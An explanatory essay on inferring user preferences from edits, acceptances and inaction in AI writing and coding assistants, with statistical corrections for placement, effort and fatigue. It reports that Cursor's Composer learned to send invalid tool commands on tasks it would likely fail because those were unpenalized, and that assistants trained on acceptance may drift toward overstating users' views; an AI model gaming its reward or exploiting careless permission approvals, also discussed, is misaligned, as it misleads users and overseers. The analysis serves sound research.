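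A suggestion the model withholds gets no reaction, so the log can't show whether the user would have liked it. Cursor's training method partly makes up for this by having the model vary its behaviour at random, so users occasionally see a doubtful suggestion. The method also needs reactions to the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

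De Moor and colleagues state, based on earlier work and not their own tests, that optimising for acceptance leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. For example, if a model gets each line of code right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and programmers accept only fully correct suggestions, they will accept 90% of one-line suggestions and 59% of five-line ones. A developer who maximises the acceptance rate will therefore favour single lines, even though a five-line suggestion yields about three accepted lines on average and a one-line suggestion yields 0.9. Cursor's actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account, which is one way to offset this incentive.

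In real tools, short suggestions don't always have higher acceptance rates than long ones. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) quotes acceptance rates from an internal Google tool of 25% for single-line suggestions and 34% for longer ones. Ansible Lightspeed itself, which writes steps for automating computer systems, averaged about six lines per suggestion and had an acceptance rate of 65.9%. That rate may be high partly because users describe the step they want before they get a suggestion, so they are already waiting for one, and because the tool handles only one specialised language. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that suggestions are trivial. These figures don't refute the argument about incentives, however, because it compares suggestions from the same model in the same situation.

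### After the Tab key

Programmers often accept a suggestion so that they can look at it properly. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, some wanted to see it with the editor's colour highlighting, and others wanted to see what Copilot would propose next. The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted intending to check them afterwards, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The two kinds of acceptance look the same in a log of key presses.

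Sahoo and colleagues tracked what users did with suggestions after accepting them. The 3,910 people in their data, who had all used Ansible Lightspeed on more than one day, received 62,099 suggestions and initially accepted 40,938. They left 24,811 of these unchanged, made small changes to 5,672, rewrote at least half of each of 2,713, and deleted 7,436. In the other 306, they changed little except the name of the module, which determines what the step does.

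Sahoo and colleagues propose a stricter measure, "strong acceptance", that counts only the suggestions users kept unchanged or changed lightly. It is 49.1% of all suggestions, compared with an initial acceptance rate of 65.9%, so users later deleted or heavily changed about a quarter of what they had accepted. The researchers can't say why users deleted so many. They suggest that grey text is hard to review, or that some users were trying out different descriptions to see what they would get.

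The stricter measure, strong acceptance, also misclassifies some suggestions. Of 1,710 accepted suggestions in which the user changed the module name, 346 involved replacing the full name with a shorter form of the same name. Strong acceptance counts all 346 as failures, although the tool's version was correct and the users just preferred the short form. These may be the most informative cases in the data for learning a user's preferences, because the edits reflect taste and don't correct errors.

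In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded what students did immediately after accepting a code suggestion. They gave 55 students in a programming course an hour to solve a problem with Clover, a completion tool that suggests one line at a time. On average, a student accepted about 35 suggestions with Tab, then left 17.1 alone, changed 17.7 straight away and deleted 0.6. A system that only counted Tab presses would have missed that students immediately revised half of what they accepted. The numbers varied widely between students, with standard deviations of around 30 for both the unchanged and the revised suggestions.

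Students also accepted a few suggestions by typing them out character by character instead of pressing Tab. The code-completion system in RLinf's experiment counts a suggestion as rejected unless the user presses Tab within ten seconds, so it would presumably have logged these as rejections. The ten-second limit also looks short. Clover's users took an average of 12.2 seconds to respond to a suggestion in any way, so a limit like this would record some rejections before the user had decided.

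To test whether students evaluated what they accepted, Hutchison and colleagues planted some suggestions that didn't fit the student's goal, such as a line that counted down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the planted ones (correlation 0.73). Some correlation is inevitable, because accepting a planted suggestion adds to both counts. But frequent accepters who chose carefully could have taken many good suggestions and still refused the bad ones. An acceptance from someone who accepts nearly everything, perhaps from habit, is weak evidence that the suggestion was good.

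GitHub now uses a wider set of measures. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft's Code | AI and VS Code teams, separates suggestions that users explicitly dismiss from those they ignore. It also counts the accepted characters that users have not reverted after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. The teams write that no single metric is enough to judge a model, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another. In one comparison, a new version reduced dismissals per user by about 10%, while the estimates for retained characters fell slightly. Neither change was statistically significant after the teams corrected for the number of comparisons.

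Their experiments also show that a user can reject the same suggestion repeatedly. Without changing the model, they kept ignored suggestions from reappearing to the same user, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. A learner that treated each dismissal as new evidence would have counted some objections several times.

Retention measures are easier to apply to code than to other work. Code usually stays in the project, where the programmer runs it and finds out whether it works. An email can't be edited after the user sends it, so finding the same wording five minutes later doesn't tell the assistant whether the user still likes it.

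### When the user does nothing

Inaction is sometimes good evidence of what people prefer. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, the robot can infer that the people who live there avoid walking on it, because they were around and could have crossed it. Similarly, a non-edit is evidence only if the user read the draft and could easily have changed it.

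How much a missing edit shows depends on how often the user reads the drafts. Suppose one user likes polite openers and never deletes them, while another dislikes them and deletes nine out of ten of those they read. If both read every draft, an opener is ten times as likely to stay in the first user's draft as in the second's. If they read only half of their drafts, the second user leaves 55% of openers in place, and the ratio drops to 1.8. If they read a tenth, the ratio is 1.1, and an opener left in place is almost no evidence that the user likes it.

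If the user leaves three openers in a row in place, an assistant that assumes the user reads every draft would multiply the odds that the user likes openers by 1,000. If the user reads only a random half of the drafts, the correct factor is 6. The assistant could reduce this error by checking whether the draft was open long enough to read, although a draft can also be open while the user is away.

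Leaving such cases out of the training data can skew what an assistant learns. When Jackson and colleagues began training Cursor's coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions, they discarded every example in which it had sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalized. The team solved the problem by counting those examples as failures. Similarly, an assistant that learned only from drafts with a clear response could come to write more drafts that users don't bother to respond to.

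### What each reaction supports

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each reaction supports by itself, and what the assistant would still need to find out.

| Reaction | Supports at most | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The user's version suited this occasion better than the draft | Why the user changed it, and whether the reason will recur |
| Rejection | Some other option was better at that moment | Which option, and whether the wording, the task or the timing was the problem |
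| Request for a suggestion | The user wanted help at that moment | What kind of help |
| Acceptance | The draft seemed worth taking, or worth a closer look | Whether the user checked it and will keep it |
| Acceptance that lasts | The draft was good enough to keep for that long | Whether the user would have liked another version better |
| Non-edit | If the user read the draft, nothing in it seemed worth the trouble of changing | Whether the user read it |
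| Suggestion ignored | The user did not take it up | Whether the user noticed it |

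## How the draft and its placement shape the reaction

A user's response to a draft depends partly on the draft itself. Someone who would write a 100-word email unaided may trim a 200-word draft to 150 words and send it. Given an 80-word draft, the same person might add a line and send 90 words. The person wants the same email in both cases, so the difference is a presentation effect, of the kind psychologists call anchoring. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) describes the risk that people who edit machine output will accept flawed text or change it lightly when they should rebuild it.

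Placement affects which drafts users look at. When an assistant lists several drafts, users look at the top one more often than the third, and they rarely accept a draft they haven't looked at. Researchers who study search engines have a correction for this that works well under certain conditions, but it doesn't correct for the influence of the draft itself.

### What editing leaves behind

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, measured the draft's pull in writing where people care about sounding like themselves. Their 81 participants each chose six tasks from a list that included wedding vows and an apology letter. They wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they listed details to include, OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote a draft from the list, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to reflect their own style. The researchers used a model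 trained to recognise texts by the same author to compare styles.

Editing brought the drafts closer to the participant's unassisted writing, and closer to that person's style than to other people's, so participants weren't just making the text sound generally human. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled what the same person had written alone.

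People edited in individual ways. One changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut a flowery phrase about someone's boundless generosity to "an amazing man". The text they left unchanged was much the same from person to person because the same model wrote it.

Despite this shortfall, participants rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Baumler and colleagues suggest two explanations. Participants may have looked for well-known signs of AI writing, such as em dashes, and missed the rest, or the style measure may pick up features that people don't consider part of their style. An assistant that keeps the leftover features misjudges the user's style if the first explanation is right, but does no harm the user would care about if the second is. The weak correlation (0.24) between participants' ratings and the measured similarity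 fits either explanation.

The measured gap between participants' edited and unassisted texts may also be too large. Participants did different tasks alone and with a draft, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the tasks, such as writing an apology and writing wedding vows. They also weren't going to use the texts, so they may have edited the drafts less than they would have for a real occasion.

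*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found several signs that human editors don't close the gap between AI-written and human-written abstracts. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors make substantially fewer edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, mainly because of qualities of the text such as readability. Authors with doctorates, however, edited the AI-written ones more. A light edit may therefore mean only that the draft read smoothly, and how much a draft is changed depends on who edits it.

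### What the assistant would learn

An assistant that learns to imitate the edited text picks up the user's changes and what remains of its own style, and attributes both to the user.

Suppose a user would write w words unaided, the draft has d words, and the user closes a fraction γ of the distance between them. The edited version then has

y′ = d + γ (w − d)

words. With w = 100, d = 200 and γ = ½, that is 150. As long as the drafts stay at 200 words, the edits keep suggesting a preference for 150.

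If the assistant learns from the edits and starts the next draft at 150 words, the user cuts that draft to 125 words and the following one to about 112. The error halves each time, but only if the user keeps noticing the remaining excess. For a feature the user never edits, γ is 0, so the assistant learns its own habit as the user's preference at the first attempt and keeps it. The features that Baumler and colleagues found in everyone's edited texts may well be of this kind, since they remained after editing by people who were trying to sound like themselves.

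Training by imitation is the most vulnerable to this problem because the model also copies what the user left unchanged. In training on comparisons, features shared by the draft and the edited version largely cancel out, so the model learns neither that the user wants them nor that it should drop them. PROSE learns from texts people wrote independently, so it avoids the problem as long as the user still writes some things without help.

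### Approving more than one would write

Writers also accept, without editing, drafts that create an impression they say they don't want. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with a political proposal (such as mandatory COVID-19 vaccination), listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models from 2025 then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph.

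The researchers asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those only slightly. The writers then chose whether to use the AI paragraph or their own to explain their opinion to someone, and they chose the AI's in 63% of cases. They weren't doing this to save work, because they had already written their own.

Another 10,017 people judged the paragraphs and their writers without knowing that AI might be involved. The AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and over 4 points more extreme. They also made writers seem clearer, less angry and better educated. These figures exclude cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so they cover only text that the writers might have used.

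Writers gave AI making their writing clearer an average acceptability rating of 81 out of 100, but gave AI making their political views seem more extreme only 35. An assistant that counts a lack of edits as approval would have recorded approval of both effects in 77% of cases.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether telling writers about this effect would change how they edited and chose. They recruited 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a notice before editing and again before choosing. One notice warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or which paragraph they preferred. More specific disclosure might still help, because a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence is at fault.

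The researchers then tried to fix the drafts instead. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 6.2, which wasn't statistically significant. They cut it by 54.6%, to 3.4 points, by having the AI write several candidate paragraphs and using two models trained on readers' ratings to pick the one they predicted would be closest in stance to the writer's own paragraph.

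But writers liked the corrected paragraphs less, preferring the AI paragraph in 48.8% of cases with the correction, compared with 58.9% without it. The corrected paragraphs also did less to make them seem confident, clear and knowledgeable. A company that judged the two versions by acceptance alone would drop the correction, and an assistant that learns from acceptance might well drift towards overstatement without anyone intending it.

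### Did the writers really endorse the text?

Some of what Röttger and colleagues call distortion may bring the text closer to the writer's actual opinion. They measure distortion against what the writer wrote unaided, but people don't always manage to write what they think, and a fluent AI draft may express a firm view better than the writer's own hesitant paragraph. In 52.1% of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

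One of their findings fits this reading. The AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident, and by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. But a model that writes in the same assured tone for everyone would produce the same pattern.

The objection counts against the idea that the writers were fooled. They also judged exaggeration as a general possibility and didn't look for it in their own paragraphs, so the study doesn't show that anyone accepted a paragraph they thought was too extreme.

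The writers chose between whole paragraphs, so their choices don't show whether they liked the overstatement or put up with it for the sake of clarity. Overstatement and clarity are also hard to separate, because readers who found a writer more extreme tended to find the writer clearer (correlation 0.52). An assistant can conclude from such a choice that the user preferred one paragraph to the other, but not that the user wants to sound firmer in future. The writers also had little at stake, and Röttger and colleagues expect that people might edit more when the text matters to them.

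### Reacting instead of composing

Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) help explain why so much of a draft survives. Nineteen people wrote a short opinion piece about whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused, an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side proposed a continuation at the cursor. Straight afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session with each participant and asked what they had been thinking.

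Many participants had stopped working out what to say and started judging whether they agreed with the suggestion. One described suggestions as "more like a default". Another accepted some suggestions because they didn't contradict what the participant had planned to write. Participants felt in control throughout because they could always change the text later.

When they did change it, they often kept the framing. One participant deleted the word "overall" from a suggestion that social media was, overall, good for society, because they weren't sure that the positives outweighed the negatives, but they left the claim itself in. An assistant that saw this deletion might record that the user dislikes filler words, when the user was expressing doubt about the argument.

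Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant. Participants who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had four times the odds of including that topic in their essay. When only text that participants had typed themselves was counted, the odds were still 65% higher. Participants' writing could also have influenced the suggestions, because the assistant based them on what the participant had already written. But it is harder to explain that way why participants with a favourable assistant wrote more about benefits such as global connections, while those with a critical one wrote more about harms such as addiction.

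So even text a user types from scratch can carry the assistant's influence if suggestions were on screen at the time. Rejecting a suggestion doesn't fully prevent this. One participant disagreed with a suggestion and then wrote about the same topic to argue against it. Bhat and colleagues caution that their assistant was deliberately opinionated and may have affected opinions more than an ordinary one would.

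The form of the assistance can also affect how much people change. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised other people's essays in Microsoft Word with two versions of an assistant. One gave its feedback in a chat panel, and the other attached short comments to the relevant passages. When the task was to improve grammar, word choice and style, students changed 22.5% of the document with the chat version and 6.8% with the comments. They pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat, compared with 35 from the comments. When the task was to improve the structure of the argument, the share they changed didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

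One student described pasting in the whole revised essay from the chat and reading it over, but having to think about which changes to apply with comments. Students felt more in control with comments but found them more demanding, rating the mental effort at 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for the chat.

The study was small, and the students had no personal stake in the essays. Still, the same people doing the same kind of task changed three times as much text with one interface as with the other. An assistant that used the amount of changed text to measure how much the user wanted to change would have inferred a different preference from each interface.

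### Correcting for what users look at

Search engines face the placement problem whenever they learn from clicks. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model in which a user clicks on a result only after looking at it. Applied to a list of drafts, the model is

P(accept) = v × a

where v is the chance that the user looks at that place in the list, and a is the chance that the user accepts the draft once they have seen it. An assistant that wants to know how good the draft is needs a, which it can get by dividing the acceptance rate by v.

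Suppose an assistant lists several drafts on each of 100 occasions. Users look at the top draft 90 times and accept it 36 times, while they look at the third draft 30 times and accept it 18 times. The third draft is therefore accepted more often when users look at it (60% versus 40%), even though the top draft has twice as many acceptances.

| Place in the list | Accepted, out of 100 | Looked at, out of 100 | Accepted once seen |
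|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 36 | 90 | 40% |
| Third | 18 | 30 | 60% |

The third draft is the better one.

A learning system can apply the correction to one reaction at a time by giving each acceptance a weight of 1/v. An acceptance at the top then counts as 1.11 acceptances, and one in third place as 3.33. The method is called inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the viewing rate v. It works because a draft earns the weight 1/v with probability v × a and otherwise earns nothing, so on average it earns

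v × a × (1/v) = a

and the viewing rate cancels out. This requires v to be above zero, since no weight can make up for a place that nobody looks at.

In *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank*, Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues (2019) prove the result for a broad class of ranking measures. They also point out that only acceptances receive a weight, so the system never has to work out whether a user ignored a draft because they disliked it or because they didn't see it.

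Joachims and colleagues tested the weights on simulated clicks, where they knew which results were relevant. A learner that took clicks at face value hardly improved with more clicks, and in one test five times as much data had no effect. With the weights, the learner approached the performance of one trained on complete and accurate relevance ratings, even though about a third of the clicks were on irrelevant results, because that noise averaged out. The bias from placement remained until the weights removed it. The method also improved the results of a working search engine for scientific articles.

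### Finding out the viewing rates

The correction depends on knowing v, and a log of acceptances doesn't show what people looked at. Joachims and colleagues estimate viewing rates by occasionally swapping the top result with one further down. The result is the same in both places, so under their model any drop in clicks comes from the place. If a draft gets 36 acceptances per 100 showings at the top and 12 in third place, users look at the third place a third as often. This ratio is enough to put drafts in the right order. In a week of swaps on the search engine for scientific articles, the lowest estimated viewing rate among the first 21 places was about 12% of the rate at the top.

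Without swaps or something similar, an acceptance rate can't separate how often users look at a suggestion from how often they accept the ones they see. A rate of 36% could mean that users look 90% of the time and accept 40% of what they see, or that both figures are 60%. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) note in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* that many different values can generally explain the same clicks equally well. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that a widely used type of ranking model can't separate the two figures if each item only ever appears in one place. Either items have to change places, or items with similar features have to appear in different places. An assistant that always puts its best guess on top may collect neither kind of data.

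The correction can fail if the assumed viewing rates are wrong. Suppose the assistant assumes users look at the third place 60% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. It then estimates that users accept the third draft 30% of the time once they see it, and again ranks it below the top draft. This estimate is still closer to the truth than the raw counts. If the assistant assumes 15% instead, it gets an impossible estimate of 120%. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating low viewing rates still gave better results than no correction, while underestimating them could do harm.

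A personal assistant also has far fewer reactions to learn from than a search engine. After ten occasions, the estimate for the third draft in the example would have a standard error of about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for the top draft, because dividing by a small viewing rate magnifies random variation as well as signal. In the simulations, the uncorrected learner did better than the corrected one when there was little data. The usual remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the noise but lets some bias back in.

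### When users trust the top place

The correction assumes that placement affects only whether users look. But some users accept the top draft because it is on top and they expect the assistant to put the best one first. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, describes a model that allows for this:

P(accept) = α × a + β

Here α corresponds to the viewing rate, and β is the share of acceptances that a position earns regardless of the draft in it. Suppose 9 of the 36 acceptances at the top come from trust alone. Then only 27 out of 90, or 30%, reflect the draft. Dividing by the viewing rate alone gives 40%, and more data won't correct this overestimate.

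If α and β are both known, an assistant can subtract β and then divide by α. Simply swapping drafts' positions doesn't separate the two effects, because a draft that moves down the list loses attention and trust together. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) simulated clicks with both effects. Every version of its method did better than the standard corrections for viewing alone, and the version designed to correct for trust did best.

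Oosterhuis also proves that a correction that adjusts reactions one by one and averages them can be unbiased only if the chance of acceptance rises linearly with the draft's value. This isn't the case when a user reads all the drafts and picks one. In a standard model of such choices, the chance of picking a draft is its share of the total value on offer. If a draft is worth 0.2 and the others together are worth 0.2, the user picks it half the time. Doubling its value to 0.4 raises the chance to two thirds, whereas a linear relationship would raise it to 100%. An assistant that offers three short replies may well face this problem, and would then need to model the set of replies as a whole, as Jeon and colleagues do.

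### One draft that every user sees

Often the assistant writes one draft rather than a list, and everyone who edits it has looked at it. The correction then changes nothing, because the viewing rate is 100% and every weight is 1. If users trim a 200-word draft to 150 words, the weighted average is still 150. This would be true even if only half the users opened the draft, because every edited email would count twice.

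The correction could still help somewhat within a long draft. If users read the last paragraph only 30% of the time, each deletion there could be counted about three times to estimate how many there would have been if everyone had read that far. But this again only makes up for reactions that are missing because users didn't read the text. The draft also influences the reactions users do give, and weighting can't recover what they would have written without it.

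Nor can the assistant work out the pull from the edits and subtract it. If a 200-word draft comes back at 150 words, the earlier formula gives

150 = 200 + γ (w − 200)

which is one equation with two unknowns. It fits a user who would write 100 words unaided and goes half the way there. It equally fits one who would write 120 words and goes five eighths of the way, or one who wants exactly 150 and edits until the email is right. However many edits they make, these three users look identical to the assistant until it varies the draft.

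## Settling for good enough, and getting tired

Users sometimes stop editing halfway because the text is already good enough to send. This is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea to a book on administration that the economist Herbert Simon published in 1947.

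Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* illustrates settling for good enough with someone selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. The seller sets a minimum price and takes the first offer that reaches it. To get the best price, the seller would need to know how likely every future offer was, which sellers don't know.

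Simon calls the minimum an aspiration level and suggests that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If that holds for drafts, a user who gets poor drafts for a month may start sending emails they would once have rewritten. The edit distance would then fall even though the drafts had not improved.

### When an edit is worth the trouble

Much of this behaviour follows from a simple model. A user makes a change only if

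gain > effort

where the gain is how much the change improves the result for the user, and the effort is the time and attention it takes. The model is only an illustration, and so are the numbers in the examples that follow.

Suppose deleting a sentence takes the user 1 unit of effort, adding one takes 5, and every change the user wants is worth 3. Out of 100 drafts, 50 have a sentence too many and 50 have one too few. The user makes all 50 deletions, because each is worth more than the effort it takes, and none of the 50 additions. The user wants more detail as often as less, but the log contains 50 deletions and no additions. An assistant that assumes the edits show everything the user wants changed will wrongly infer a preference for brevity, and more drafts like these will strengthen that inference.

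An assistant that knew how much effort each kind of edit takes could learn more from each edit. If a deletion takes 1 unit of effort and an addition takes 5, a deletion shows that the change was worth more than 1 to the user, and an addition shows that it was worth more than 5. Suppose the user wants 50 of each, and the value of a wanted change varies evenly between 0 and 10. The user then makes 90% of the wanted deletions and 50% of the wanted additions, or about 45 deletions and 25 additions. Dividing these counts by 0.9 and 0.5 recovers the true 50 and 50, much as dividing by viewing rates corrects for placement. But if every change is worth 3, the user never adds anything, and no weight can correct for that. The assistant would have to make additions easier, for example by offering a button that asks for more detail.

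Opening a draft for editing also takes effort. Suppose it takes 4 units, on top of 1 for each deletion. If the only thing wrong with a draft is an unwanted opener, deleting it brings a net gain of 2, less than the 4 needed to open the draft, so the user sends it unchanged. If a draft has three unwanted phrases, including the opener, deleting them brings a net gain of 6, so the user opens the draft and removes all three. An assistant that compared the two emails might conclude that the user likes openers in some situations and dislikes them in others.

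### Satisficing as a lower rationality setting

Jeon and colleagues fit satisficing into their exponential choice rule, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. Jeon and colleagues use the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probabilities as widely as the average shortfall allows and so assumes nothing more about the person. If p(c) is the probability of choosing option c, and r(c) is its value, the problem is to

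maximise −[sum of p(c) log p(c)], subject to [sum of p(c) r(c)] = best value − ε

The solution makes p(c) proportional to exp(β r(c)), which is the exponential rule. A larger tolerated shortfall ε gives a lower rationality setting β.

For example, take two options worth 2 and 0. A person with a β of 1 takes the worse one 12% of the time, an average shortfall of 0.24. A person who tolerates an average shortfall of 0.54 has a β of 0.5 and takes the worse one 27% of the time. If the assistant doesn't know which option is worth 2, one choice by the first person multiplies the odds that the chosen option is the better one by 7.4, while one choice by the second multiplies them by only 2.7.

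A lower β therefore makes the assistant slower to draw conclusions. This suits a user whose lapses vary in direction, because it treats satisficing as noise. It doesn't help with a user who cuts but never adds. Fifty deletions and no additions are evidence of a taste for brevity at any β above zero, unless the assistant also subtracts the effort each option takes from its value.

The exponential rule also leaves out the order in which people consider their options. Suppose an assistant lists three replies, worth 5, 6 and 9 to a user who takes the first one worth at least 5. The user takes the reply worth 5, but would take the one worth 9 if the list were reversed. At β = 1, the exponential rule gives the best reply a 94% chance in either order, because it depends only on what the replies are worth. Simon noticed a similar difficulty in chess. A player who finds a forced win generally plays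 it without checking for another, so predicting the move requires knowing the order in which the player considers moves.

If the assistant always lists the reply worth 5 first, every choice seems to confirm that the user likes it best. Shuffling the list removes this bias, but the user then takes each reply a third of the time, and the assistant learns only that all three are good enough. The correction for viewing rates doesn't suit this user either, because it assumes that the chance of looking at a reply depends only on its place in the list. This user reads the second reply only if the first isn't good enough. An assistant that knew this could infer from a choice of the third reply that the first two weren't good enough.

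### When editing stops because the user is tired

As users tire during a session, each edit can take more effort, so they let small faults go but still fix serious ones. Or their attention can drop, so they miss serious faults as well.

Suppose a user sends 20 emails in an afternoon, and every draft contains four phrases the user dislikes. Deleting a phrase brings 3 units of benefit. Each deletion takes 1 unit of effort in the first email and 0.2 more in each later email, so by the eleventh the effort equals the benefit and the user stops editing. The log shows four deletions in each of the first ten emails and none in the last ten. It would look the same if the assistant had learned all four dislikes after the tenth email, but this assistant has learned nothing. A method like CIPHER, which treats a nearly unedited draft as confirmation, would store the preferences it used for the last ten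 drafts as correct.

The assistant can tell these cases apart by occasionally writing a late draft without using what it has learned, or by looking at how the user responds after resting.

| Draft | Deletions if the assistant has learned | Deletions if the user is tired |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the session, using the learned preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Late in the session, without them | 4 | 0 |
| First of the next morning, using the learned preferences | 0 | 4 |

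The next-morning comparison takes no extra work from the user, but it detects only tiredness that goes away overnight. A user who has got into the habit of sending drafts unread will leave the morning draft unedited too. Drafts written without the learned preferences would also reveal this habit, though they give an attentive user extra work. The assistant should choose these drafts at random, because otherwise they might be the easy ones or all fall at the same time of day.

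### Drift among people who label text

Studies of people who label text for research give some evidence of how judgements change over a long series. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students worked through a training batch and then seven larger ones. Agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first larger batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

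Runs of identical labels also got longer, averaging 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But a random sequence with the same overall mix of labels as the finished dataset would have runs of about 1.6 labels. A batch with an unusually large share of neutral tweets would also lengthen an alert student's runs, so longer runs are fairly weak evidence of fatigue.

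The students' speed did not indicate quality. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off. An assistant that discounted quick reactions as signs of tiredness could easily discount those of practised users.

The time between the students' labels for the same tweet best predicted whether they disagreed. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with coursework deadlines, and the students spread them over more days, so the effect of the delay is hard to separate from that of a busy term or of the project's length.

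Other annotators have shown little drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators labelled examples in random order, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Each annotator's examples included 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of them, and the other for 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, so these changes nearly cancelled out and look like noise. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, too few to show a trend.

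The second annotator called more examples annoying in a later batch, on a different day. For one group of recent papers, the share rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, although it stayed flat within each batch. This looks more like a difference between days than the annotator getting tired. The examples came in random order, so such a change affects every kind of example about equally, and comparisons between kinds remain fairly reliable.

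Users' requests don't arrive in random order, which creates a problem that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk help to describe. They treat a rater's judgement as dependent on the rater's state, such as being strained, so that the data show an average over states:

P(prefers A to B) = average over states s of P(prefers A to B in state s)

Suppose a user keeps the longer of two drafts 80% of the time when rested and 40% when tired, and is tired for half of these choices. The assistant sees 60%, and more data won't bring that figure closer to 80%. Learning separate preferences for each context may not help. If the user writes to colleagues in the morning and to friends late at night, when tired, the assistant will conclude that the user wants shorter emails to friends.

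Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from human raters yet and plan a pilot study of the outputs of publicly available models. They note that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task. A personal assistant can at least count the drafts the user has already dealt with that day.

### Approving without reading

Coding agents provide more direct evidence because they often ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it submits. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, and plans may need changes more often, so these rates alone don't show that users approve without reading.

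Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline fits fatigue, although testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. Fatigue can't explain why about 83% approved the dangerous command early on. Rejecting a command with a keypress takes no more effort than approving it, so the testers probably hadn't read the command properly or hadn't understood it. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check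 that replaces most permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

If users in general approved 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of dangerous ones, as these testers did, an approval would be very weak evidence of what they want. It would raise the odds that a command was ordinary by a factor of only 1.1, while a rejection would raise the odds that it was dangerous by a factor of about 4.5.

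Developers' own accounts also suggest that many requests get little attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages are rough, and people may well understate how careless they have become.

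The same survey suggests that people give more attention to requests that matter more, as the gain-and-effort model would predict. In it, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across seven types of action in a survey of 203 developers. The share who often approved without close review was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

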